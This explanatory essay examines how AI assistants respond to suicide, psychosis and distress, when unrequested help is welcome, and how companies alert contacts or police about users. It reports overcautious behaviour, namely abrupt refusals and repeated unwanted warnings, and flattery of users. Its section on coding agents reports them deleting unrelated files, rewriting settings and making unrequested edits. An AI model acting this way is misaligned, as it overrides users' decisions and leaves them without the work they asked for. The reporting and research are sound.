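In December 2025 Anthropic published results on how its models handle conversations about suicide and self-harm. The table gives the share of cases in which each model responded appropriately by the company's own standards. The last row concerns flattery.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm | 97.2% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
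| Invented conversation over several messages | 56% | – | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation about suicide or mental health | 36% | – | 73% | 91% |
| Taking over a real conversation and correcting earlier flattery | – | 37% | 16.5% | 10% |

For the tests in the last two rows, Anthropic took conversations that users had shared, most of them with older models, and had the new model continue them from the middle. This is hard because the new model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

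The results support Morrin's argument about length. Opus 4.5 failed on 1.4% of single messages and on 14% of the longer conversations. The two tests used different material, so the tenfold difference shouldn't be taken literally, but anyone who saw only the single-message result would think the problem nearly solved. Newer models appear to have held these gains. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, generally matches or outperforms its predecessor on a group of safety evaluations that includes mental health.

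Anthropic ran the December tests without the system prompt, to observe the model's underlying tendencies, so the results can't show whether the passage on mania and psychosis or the long-conversation reminder helped. There seem to be no published figures on the effect of either.

The tests are also better at detecting when Claude fails to offer help than when it offers help the user didn't want. Anthropic found that Claude almost never refused harmless questions, for instance from people researching suicide prevention (0.075% of the time for Opus 4.5). But a count of refusals would miss replies that answer the question after three sentences of unwanted concern. The tests of longer conversations did include whether Claude offered resources "without being overbearing", but Anthropic published only one combined score.

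The row on flattery gives the clearest evidence of a trade-off. Haiku 4.5 corrected earlier flattery more than three times as often as Opus 4.5. Anthropic attributes this to training that encouraged Haiku to push back, which it found in testing "can sometimes feel excessive to the user". Anthropic reduced this tendency in Opus, which made the model friendlier but less likely to correct earlier flattery.

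### Harm from breaking off

When a conversation turns to suicide, some assistants abruptly give a helpline number and refuse to continue. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that this can itself cause harm, which they call "abrupt refusal secondary harm". A person with few others to talk to describes something painful, feels understood, and then gets a scripted refusal. They may feel ashamed or abandoned when they most need steady contact, and become less willing to seek help anywhere.

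They reason partly from psychotherapy, where a therapist who ends treatment without preparation breaches professional ethics. A therapist who acts to protect a patient in a crisis normally explains what she is doing and stays with the patient. Morrin makes the same comparison and cites evidence that patients whose therapy ends early tend to do worse, and that callers to crisis lines often improve during the call, so a lost connection can interrupt their recovery. Morrin also says this evidence does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful, because patients who were already doing badly may be more likely to leave therapy.

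Ni and Yang offer a concept and a proposal, with no data of their own beyond an anonymous user's post on the social network RedNote. They propose that the assistant explain its limits before any crisis arises. If a risk appeared, it would acknowledge the person's feelings, explain in plain words which of its rules applied, and offer two to four safe options, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. It would take responsibility for the limit so that the person didn't feel blamed, and then help with the chosen step.

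The early explanation is the most useful part, because people who know in advance what an assistant will do if they mention suicide have at least some say in the matter and are less shocked when it intervenes. The sample wording is less convincing. "Let's slow down for a moment" and "How does that feel to hear?" are close to the phrases that GPT-5.2's users mocked. A person in despair might welcome them, but someone flagged by mistake would have to get through several stages of sympathy before getting an answer to her question. Ni and Yang include avoiding false positives in their checklist but don't explain how to do it.

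### Being taken for ill by mistake

Because psychosis and mania are so rare, such mistakes are likely to be common. Someone told that she may be losing touch with reality can't easily disprove it, and her anger may seem to confirm it. A person who has had a psychotic episode may start to doubt a sound judgement.

The worst mistakes concern people whose alarming story is true. A woman who writes that her husband has been tracking her phone and reading her messages may sound paranoid, but her account may be accurate. The psychologist Brendan Maher named this kind of error the Martha Mitchell effect, after the wife of President Nixon's attorney general. People attributed her claims about wrongdoing around the White House to mental illness until the Watergate scandal confirmed them.

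Claude has also made the opposite error, by confirming users' suspicions about relatives or the police that it could not check. In both situations it knows only what one person has typed. It could tell the woman that such tracking happens and how to check her phone for it, without declaring her right or deluded.

### Once or repeatedly

An assistant that notices something worrying has to choose whether to mention it once or keep returning to it. Psychosis-bench, a set of twelve-message scenarios that Morrin describes, offers some support for repetition. The models that did best at not feeding delusions also offered help earlier and kept offering it. But the users in those scenarios were scripted, so the results can't show whether the offers made anyone feel better.

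Evidence from real people is less favourable. OpenAI stated in court that ChatGPT had directed the Californian boy to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months. If that is correct, the suggestion had long since stopped having any effect, and a different response was needed. In Sharma's study of Claude conversations, some users kept asking for reassurance even after Claude had repeatedly pointed out that they were doing so.

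Doctors respond similarly to automated reminders. Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they saw during a patient's visit. This suggests that unnecessary warnings make people more likely to ignore the necessary ones that follow. The study was observational and its subjects were professionals at work, so it is only a rough guide to how a distressed person reacts to a chatbot.

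On current evidence, it seems better for an assistant to raise a concern once and return to it only if something new happens. Repeating it after the person has answered mainly shows her that the assistant ignored her answer.

### Before or after the answer

Complaints about GPT-5.2 were largely about the order in which it said things. In another of OpenAI's comparisons, a user asks for help with the flight of an arrow over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 explains at length what it cannot help with before getting to the physics, while GPT-5.3 begins with the physics. A concern placed at the start delays the information people asked for, while they can read or ignore one placed at the end.

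Anthropic's 2026 prompt uses both positions. If someone asks a factual question about suicide, Claude answers it, and at the end notes that the subject is sensitive and offers to help find support. If someone has described distress and asks for information they could use to hurt themselves, Claude withholds the information and responds to the distress.

Morrin gives an example of why the exception is necessary. In one test scenario, a user mentions losing a job and then asks for a list of high bridges. GPT-5, which the testers had instructed to act as a therapist, supplied the list. A kind sentence after the list would not have made up for it. So a concern can wait until after a harmless answer, as with Hannah's question about the house, but it has to come first when the answer itself could be dangerous.

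A company can also show concern outside the reply. On Claude's website, a small model scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts, and when it finds them, a banner appears with links to helplines and trained staff. The banner doesn't change the answer or make any claim about the person's state of mind. It also appears for fiction about suicide, where it interrupts a novelist only briefly. Anthropic has not said how many people follow the links.

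Nobody seems to have published an experiment on order. A company could easily run one by randomly varying where the same sentence appears and recording how many people respond to it, how many leave, and how many accept the offer of help.

### A question or a label

There is better evidence on whether to ask or tell, but it comes from conversations between people. In a study published in 1993, William Miller and colleagues randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to counselling that was either confrontational or focused more on listening. The more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later. Stubborn drinkers may have provoked more confrontation, so the counselling style may not explain the whole difference, but the study offers little support for telling people bluntly what is wrong with them.

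In 2014 Tommy Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked about suicide, though many people worry that a direct question could plant the idea. Most of the questions came from researchers and clinicians, who could respond to the answers.

Anthropic's 2026 prompt is stricter than this evidence requires. Anthropic tells Claude that if it suspects a mental health crisis, it should avoid asking questions to assess the person's safety and instead express its concern directly and offer resources. Anthropic doesn't explain the rule, but the reason may be that Claude can't do much with the answers, whereas a clinician who hears that a patient has a suicide plan can stay in the room and call a colleague.

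An assistant can make an ordinary remark about something the person has said, rather than ask a clinical question or apply a label. If Hannah has mentioned twice that she hasn't slept since Sunday, the assistant can answer her question about the house and then ask whether anyone is helping her with her father. She is free to answer that her brother is coming tomorrow, or that she works nights. Telling her "You seem to be in crisis" would claim knowledge that the assistant does not have.

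## Experiments with assistants that offer help before they are asked

If an assistant asks Hannah whether anyone is helping her with her father, it is still raising something she hadn't asked about, and she may take even a gentle question to mean that she isn't coping. Researchers have mostly studied how people react to unrequested offers of help in office work, programming and mathematics, where they can also measure how much people get done.

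### Help that casts doubt on the person helped

Self-threat is a person's feeling that something casts doubt on their competence or standing. Unrequested help can cause it by suggesting that the helper thought the person couldn't manage. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) ran two experiments with full-time workers in the United States to test whether unrequested help from an AI has this effect.

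In the first experiment, 761 people imagined being on a consulting team preparing a presentation for a client. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. In some versions, the participant asked for help and the helper agreed. In the others, a message popped up during the work, beginning "Hey, let me help you with this" and telling the participant to upload the data. Participants then rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including that the helper made them question their competence and that it was challenging their status.

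Harari and Amir's second experiment, with 571 people, replaced ChatGPT with "PPointAI", an assistant built into PowerPoint. Depending on the version, it helped on request, offered to help and asked whether to proceed, or announced that it had drafted the presentation without asking.

| Helper | How the help came about | Self-threat (1–7) | Willingness to accept the help (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
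| Colleague | Unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT | Requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT | Unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| PPointAI | Requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| PPointAI | Unrequested offer | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| PPointAI | Unrequested draft | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Harari and Amir report effect sizes as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that a condition explains. In the first experiment, whether the help was requested explained about 6% of the variation in self-threat (0.061). Most of that effect came from the colleague (0.069). The figure for ChatGPT was only 0.008, which corresponds to a rise of about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the second experiment, the three kinds of help explained about 2% of the variation (0.022).

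The effect was smaller for ChatGPT because people already found asking ChatGPT for help more threatening than asking Taylor. Harari and Amir suggest that a colleague's help is easier to accept because people can return the favour, which they can't do with an AI. When the help was unrequested, the threat people felt did not differ significantly between the two helpers.

All the self-threat scores are well below 4, the midpoint of the scale. On average, people disagreed that the help threatened them and were inclined to accept it even when they hadn't asked for it. The experiments are therefore evidence of mild discomfort.

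In the second experiment, the offer of help produced slightly more self-threat than the finished draft, though the difference was not significant. This result doesn't support the common assumption among designers that asking permission removes the discomfort. It doesn't prove that the two are equally threatening, but judging from the published figures, any advantage from asking is probably no more than about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. The two versions also differed in other ways. For example, people who accepted the offer would still have had to upload their data.

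Participants were reacting to imagined scenarios, so they had no real deadline and never saw whether the draft was any good. In real use, a useful draft late in the evening might make up for a small insult, while a third pop-up in ten minutes might make it much worse. The threat was probably also larger than it would be for formatting a spreadsheet, because people expect a client to judge their presentation.

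Participants who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help, and Harari and Amir treat the feeling as the cause. But they varied the help, not the feeling, so a general distrust of AI could explain part of the link.

### Working assistants for code, calculus and puzzles

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, built a programming assistant that could offer help without being asked. They had 65 students write Python for 40 minutes, half the time with this assistant and half with an ordinary chat assistant. The proactive assistant read the student's code and listed suggestions as one-line summaries, which the student could open or delete. It made no suggestions while the student was typing, but could do so after five seconds of inactivity if 20 seconds had passed since the last ones. If the student ran the code and got an error, it responded at once.

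Students completed 12 to 18% more tasks with proactive assistants than with the ordinary one. For one group, the researchers cut the 20-second wait to five seconds, raised the number of suggestions from three to five and removed some of the prompts that guided the model. This version also made students more productive, but they were half as likely to prefer it to the ordinary assistant. The researchers made all three changes together, so they can't tell how much of the drop came from more frequent suggestions alone.

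The productivity gain is also hard to interpret because the ordinary assistant could see the students' code only if they pasted it in. Part of the gain may have come from the other assistant's access to the code rather than from its offering help unasked.

In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, Kotalwar, Borchers and colleagues (2026) had 117 adults solve calculus problems on paper under a phone camera. One AI tutor could not see the page, a second could see it whenever the learner asked a question, and a third also checked it between questions and could step in unasked. The third tutor stepped in only if it found a clear mistake that mattered or if the learner had been stuck on the same step for some time. A pause alone was not enough, since people also pause to think.

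The third tutor sent each person about four unrequested messages and 16 replies to questions in 35 minutes. Learners rated the unrequested help as supportive, and about a third wanted more of it. Six of the 40 people in this group never asked for help, and five of those six got unrequested messages without ever writing to the tutor, so an assistant that only answered questions would not have helped them.

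On a test taken afterwards without AI, people with the third tutor scored about two thirds of a point higher, out of nine, than people with the second. This could easily be chance, because the experiment was too small to detect differences of less than about 0.9 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people tolerate occasional, well-founded interruptions than that they learn more from them. The participants had also agreed to point a camera at their work, so people who dislike an AI watching them probably declined to take part.

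PEARL, an assistant for a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming, sent advice every time a player added a link to the board, unless the player switched this off. In *Oops, Not Now*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) tested it on ten players with computer science degrees, and at least five minimised or abandoned it. Four complained about the interruptions. One said that PEARL commented on every update "even though you haven't finished your updates", and another said that it gave the answer before he had asked. Several of the same players liked PEARL's explanations when they had asked for them.

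Besides the problems with its timing, PEARL gave advice that three players found generic or repetitive. Games may also be an unusually bad place for unrequested help. People play puzzle games to solve the puzzles themselves, and a correct hint at the wrong moment can keep them from doing so.

Users can also decide in advance when an assistant should step in. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) gave 66 people sliding-block puzzles and a budget that shrank with every second and every AI move. One group had no AI, and another could press a button for help. A third group set a timer before each puzzle that could, for example, have the AI make five moves after they did nothing for ten seconds.

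The button and timer groups performed about equally well, but people with the timer viewed the AI more favourably. They had chosen the conditions for the interruption themselves, only minutes before. They were pleased with the help even though they ended with slightly less money than people without any AI.

*Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 330 secondary-school pupils in China what an AI tutor should do if it could detect that they were stuck. About 52% wanted small hints first and stronger help only if they needed it, which is close to scaffolding. Another 24% wanted help only on request, 20% welcomed reminders or assistance, and 3% wanted no unrequested help. In a separate question about being stuck, only 3% wanted the tutor to give them the correct answer.

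The pupils may not behave this way with a real tutor. Their teachers passed on the survey invitation, and pupils with a teacher in mind may well say that hints are better than answers. In Liu's fractions experiment, most of the adults who could use GPT-5 mainly asked it for answers.

A tutor has to watch pupils to know when they are stuck, and not all pupils in the same survey were willing to share the data it might use. About three quarters would let it use their problem-solving steps and 55% the time they had spent stuck, but only 35% would let it use information about whether they were paying attention.

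### When a guess is good enough to act on

In 1999 Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed a way to decide when a program should act without being asked. Luo and colleagues describe his example, LookOut, as a calendar program that read a message and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an event.

Suppose Hannah's sister emails to suggest meeting on Thursday, and an assistant could put the meeting in Hannah's calendar. Let p be the probability that Hannah wants this. If she does, she gains a benefit B. If she doesn't, she bears a cost C. Doing nothing counts as zero. On average, acting is then worth

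pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or, after collecting the terms that contain p, when

p > C/(B + C)

Suppose the benefit is 4 and the harm from a mistake is 1, because Hannah only has to delete the entry. The threshold is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.20, so the assistant should act even if it expects to be wrong almost four times out of five. If the assistant would also write back to her sister to accept, the harm from a mistake might be 3, and the threshold would rise to 3/(4 + 3), or about 0.43.

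Horvitz included asking first as a third option. If a question has a small downside q for Hannah, whatever she answers, asking is worth pB − q on average. Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above q/B, and better than acting when p is below 1 − q/C. The table gives the best choice when the benefit B is 4 and q is 0.5.

| Cost of a mistake | Do nothing | Ask first | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
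| 1 | p below 0.125 | p from 0.125 to 0.50 | p above 0.50 |
| 3 | p below 0.125 | p from 0.125 to 0.83 | p above 0.83 |

If a question bothers the user only a little, asking is the best choice over much of the range, especially when mistakes do a lot of harm. But the experiment with PPointAI gives reason to doubt that questions bother people so little. If a question bothers Hannah as much as an unwanted calendar entry would, so that both count as a loss of 1, asking is never better than acting. Asking whether to reply to her sister would still be worthwhile, because an unwanted question can't do as much damage as an unwanted email. Offering help instead of acting saves the user from having to undo a mistake, even if it does little to protect her pride.

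Clippy, the animated paper clip that Microsoft included in Office 97, usually asked before helping. When someone seemed to be starting a letter, it popped up and offered help. But most people who type "Dear" at the top of a page already know how to write a letter, so they were unlikely to want help and would have benefited little from it. If the benefit of accepted help was 1 and the harm of an interruption was 0.5, Clippy should have appeared only when at least half of the people it interrupted would accept. Horvitz's research group had built a prototype that took the user's skill into account, but the version Microsoft sold did not.

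Clippy also reappeared after users dismissed it. The formula treats each interruption as if it were the first, but a person who has dismissed four offers is likely to find the fifth more annoying. Chen's students found the more frequent suggestions more annoying, even though they got more done.

### When help increases the demand for help

Horvitz's rule also omits the effect of help on the user's later abilities. Suppose each intervention reduces the user's self-sufficiency by D, because the user misses a chance to practise. Acting is then worth pB − (1 − p)C − D, and the threshold becomes (C + D)/(B + C). If the benefit B is 4, the harm C from a mistake is 1 and the loss D is 1, the threshold doubles from 0.20 to 0.40. If D is as large as B, the assistant has no reason to act even when it is certain that the user wants help.

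Nobody seems to have measured D for an assistant that steps in unasked. It must be close to zero for calendar entries, since few people need practice at making them. It may be larger for mathematics, since people who had got direct answers from an AI later tended to solve fewer problems alone. A good hint could even make D negative by teaching the person something. Kotalwar's tutor was meant to do this by pointing out an error and giving one hint, without supplying the corrected expression.

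Lost self-sufficiency also changes p. A programmer might at first want help with 30% of her errors, while her assistant steps in every time. If an intervention is worth 4 when she wants it and −1 when she doesn't, it is worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 on average. After a year with little practice at debugging, she wants help with 60% of her errors, and the average rises to 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.0. A company that tracked only this average would conclude that its assistant had become four times as useful, although the assistant hadn't changed and the programmer had got worse at her job.

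Asking her permission each time wouldn't prevent this, because she would say yes more and more often and mean it.

### Coding agents that change more than the request

A coding agent is a program that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. It often acts without asking about each step, and the programmer may not notice everything it has changed.

If a programmer asks an agent, "Why is this function slow?", the agent could explain the reason or rewrite the function. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) treats the rewrite as unauthorised, on the principle that "a critique is not a work order". The programmer may have wanted to judge the diagnosis and decide whether a faster function was worth the trouble. If the agent rewrites it, the agent has made that decision for her, and she has new code to check.

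Unrequested additions can also break a fix that works. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a task in Astropy, a software library for astronomers, that required one new option for writing tables. A model working alone solved it with a 24-line patch, or set of changes, that passed the tests. In another set-up, an AI reviewer and an AI critic questioned the agent's work. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately. This was unrelated to the request, but the critic let the question through. The agent then added code for reading tables, removed a setting that had been stable, and produced a 32-line patch that failed.

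Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measured how much of what coding agents change is unneeded. They collected 7,660 successful patches that 18 models produced with GitHub's coding agent. They split each patch into blocks, undid one block at a time and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

On the larger of the two sets of tasks, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers who had originally fixed the same problems. But 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, both of which programmers often welcome without having asked for them. The agents' tests caught 68% of the bugs that the researchers planted to check them.

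In the program code itself, about 11% of the blocks in an average agent patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' patches. Under a second way of judging need, the agents' share was 4.5 percentage points higher than the developers'. However, this method also counted a block as needed if its effect matched that of the developers' patch, which favours the developers. So it isn't clear that agents leave more unneeded code than people do.

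Of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues probed, 89% changed how the program behaved, for example by hiding an error that it would previously have reported. A programmer who skims the patch because the tests passed could easily miss such a change. But tests don't cover everything a developer wants, so some of the "unneeded" blocks may have been useful. The researchers also left out patches that failed, so their figures don't include cases like the one in Astropy. They work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

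One possible safeguard is to have the agent check its own work. Goel and colleagues told the models to justify every change in their finished patches and drop whatever they couldn't justify. The models found only 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they dropped was needed.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested whether coding agents stay within the limits of a task. Agents made unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59% of cases, and on system tasks they left behind unrequested test or draft scripts in up to 79% of runs. These are the highest rates reported, not averages, and a stray script is usually easy to delete.

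Deleted files may be impossible to recover. If a correct deletion is worth 4 and a wrong one is worth −96, then under Horvitz's formula an agent should delete a file without asking only when it is more than 96% sure that the user wants it gone. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents given harmless tasks would take steps that nobody had authorised, such as deleting unrelated files or rewriting settings that the user had never mentioned. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took no such steps when the request stated what it was authorised to do, but it did in 17.1% of the same tasks when that statement was removed. Ordinary requests are often closer to the second case, because people who ask for a bug fix seldom list the files that the agent should leave alone.

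## Alerting relatives, contacts or the police about a user

A company that warns somebody about a user can't take the warning back, whereas a programmer can often restore a file that a coding agent deleted by mistake. If the company has misjudged the user, she may have to explain herself to a frightened parent or the police. If it is right, the warning could save her life or somebody else's. People tried to automate such warnings long before ChatGPT, and one early attempt in Britain lasted nine days.

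Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline, launched a free Twitter add-on called Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. The charity wanted to give people a second chance to notice when a friend seemed to need help. People signed up to monitor the accounts they followed. An algorithm searched those accounts' tweets for phrases such as "help me" and "hate myself", according to The Independent's *Samaritans suspends app amidst fears it could be used to troll*. When it found one, the subscriber got an email with a link to the tweet and advice on offering support.

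Samaritans did not ask or notify the people who had written the tweets. A petition, *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, put the number of monitored accounts at over 900,000 one day after the launch. Only about 3,000 people had activated the app by 4 November, so on average it monitored hundreds of accounts for each user. Samaritans then let people opt out by direct message, but only those who had heard of the app could do so.

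Many of the objections came from Twitter users with mental health problems. They pointed out that a bully could sign up as easily as a friend and learn when his target was most vulnerable. They also feared that people would censor their tweets and lose the support they had found on Twitter. Samaritans suspended the app on 7 November, apologised a week later and closed it for good in March 2015. The UK's data protection regulator concluded that the charity had not complied with the Data Protection Act, according to Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015).

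The evidence for the app was also weak. Samaritans cited a 2013 study that had found an association between rates of at-risk Twitter users and suicide rates. Such an association can hold across whole populations even if a single tweet, such as "hate myself" from someone who may have just missed a train, reveals very little about its author.

### Who hears about a ChatGPT user

ChatGPT conversations are private, so an alert about one reveals more than an alert about a public tweet. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a small team that reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and could report imminent threats to the police. At that time, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It has since added alerts to people the user knows.

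The table combines the rules in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) with those in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

| Who gets the alert | Trigger | Who decides | What OpenAI discloses | Prior agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teenager's parent | Possible signs of acute distress | Automated system, then trained reviewers | Only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe; no access to conversations | The teenager accepts a link to the parent's account |
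| An adult's trusted contact | Talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern | Automated system, then trained reviewers | That self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way; no chat details | The user chooses the contact, who must accept |
| The police | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Automated system, trained reviewers, then a deeper investigation | Not specified; in one Florida case, two months of the user's messages | None beyond OpenAI's general terms |

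Teenagers' agreement may not be freely given if their parents insist on linking their accounts. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to roll out in May 2026, comes closest to answering the complaints about Radar. Suppose Hannah names her sister, who accepts within the week allowed. Later, the automated system flags something Hannah writes. ChatGPT tells her that OpenAI may notify her sister, and suggests ways Hannah could start a conversation with her sister herself. Reviewers then look at what Hannah wrote, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its target. If they are worried, OpenAI sends her sister a short message asking her to check in on Hannah, with a link to advice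 on how to do it.

The warning gives Hannah a chance to ring her sister first. OpenAI doesn't describe any way for her to cancel the alert, although she can remove her contact in the settings at any time. The message is vague, which protects Hannah's privacy but also means her sister can't tell whether Hannah is in danger or a reviewer has misread her. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

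Hannah's consent could also be out of date. Her sister may have been the obvious choice in January, but if they have stopped speaking by June, an alert would still go to her sister. People who have nobody to name can't use the feature, and they probably include some of those who need it most.

OpenAI can refer users to the police without their having opted in. Its software scans for signs of violence, and trained staff read what it flags in context. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for a fuller investigation, in which mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult judgements. Referral does not require the user to have stated a target, a weapon and a time. For self-harm, contacting the police is at most a last resort. Altman wrote in September 2025 that if a user under 18 was suicidal, OpenAI would try to reach the parents, and would contact the authorities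 if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent.

Anthropic also reports users. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* quotes its privacy policy, under which the company may disclose information when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. This policy is broader than OpenAI's published standard, which does not mention property and requires the risk to be imminent.

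On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a chat automatically when someone fixates on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens repeatedly, the company may pause the account. Some users who would never meet the threshold for a police referral will therefore have their chats ended, which risks the harm that Ni and Yang described from abrupt refusals.

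### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and a brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police (*ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, The Independent).

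OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account in June 2025. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that she had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI decided that her messages did not show the credible and imminent planning that its threshold then required. In Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026), OpenAI defends keeping the threshold high, arguing that excessive enforcement can distress young people and their families, for example if police arrive unannounced.

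A report might not have prevented the attack. The police already knew the family and had visited the home several times over mental health concerns. With OpenAI's information, officers might have asked about guns, or they might have just made another visit like the earlier ones.

Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company would report the same account if it were discovered today. OpenAI had relaxed its criteria for reporting, which no longer required a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. The company promised Canadian police a direct point of contact, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds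 in its automated systems.

According to the letter, OpenAI had begun revising its criteria "several months ago", apparently before the shooting. But BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Altman agreed only in March, at Solomon's request, to apply the new standards to cases OpenAI had flagged in the past. If OpenAI had reviewed those cases as soon as it changed its criteria, it might have found this one in time.

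In April, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to DW. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". The New York Times (2026) reported in September that survivors had filed 30 lawsuits, on top of seven that victims' families had filed in April. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have called the police when it closed the account. The province also sued the company in California, and its attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

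Critics had attacked OpenAI for the opposite reason in August 2025. Al-Sibai describes the anger when users learned that the company was scanning their conversations and might report them to the police. After the shooting, Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, predicted in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) that more users would be wrongly flagged if reporting became stricter. He compared such reporting to no-fly lists, which have barred innocent people who then struggled to get their names removed. He does not object to monitoring in principle but thinks society should set the rules rather than companies.

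OpenAI's decision is hard to judge from outside because the company has not published the messages. British Columbia's attorney general says the company refused to give them to the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (paNOW, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

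To judge the decision not to alert the police, we would need the full transcript, the number of other users OpenAI banned for similar messages that summer, and the number of those who went on to hurt anyone. The decision looks poor if Van Rootselaar's messages were among the worst, but if thousands of harmless users wrote much the same, reporting all of them would have meant thousands of police visits.

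### Disputed alerts and confirmed mistakes

No confirmed case of a mistaken ChatGPT alert seems to have become public. This is only mildly reassuring, because a relative who gets a needless message has little reason to tell a journalist, and OpenAI does not publish its errors.

The most serious dispute concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that over two months the farmer allegedly discussed with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

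The missing replies could matter a great deal. A man who types "I'd do it at night, when they're asleep" may be revealing a plan or answering a question about the villain in his novel. OpenAI's reviewers can see which, but a detective who has only the man's messages can't. Still, the lawyer's complaint doesn't show that the alert was wrong, and the reviewers may have had good grounds for it.

Two reports by Anthropic are also inconclusive. In August 2026 it notified the police about a user in San Francisco who had threatened its chief executive and claimed to have bought a rifle. The police did not arrest or charge him, which could mean that he was harmless or that they lacked evidence. In September a Florida woman told Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and the next day she allegedly mentioned a new gun. She described the conversation as a diary, which people don't expect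 anyone else to read, but she now faces a felony charge under a law on threats that another person may be able to view.

Automated monitoring has led to clear mistakes elsewhere. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photographs as child abuse. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. In 2025 the Associated Press described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who spent a night in a cell after Gaggle, software that schools use to monitor pupils' accounts, flagged an offensive joke. In one Kansas school district, officials judged nearly two thirds of about 1,200 Gaggle alerts to be non-issues.

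### Why most alerts can be false

When a danger is rare, even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. This example assumes a million users, of whom 0.15% are at risk of suicide, in line with OpenAI's weekly estimate. The other rates below are invented for illustration.

The 0.15% comes to 1,500 people. A detector that catches 90% of them finds 1,350 and misses 150. The remaining 998,500 users are not at risk, and if the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises 9,985 false alarms. Of its 11,335 alerts, only about 12% are right. The general formula is

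share of alerts that are right = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

where r is the share of users at risk, d the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags.

| Wrongly flagged (f) | People correctly flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
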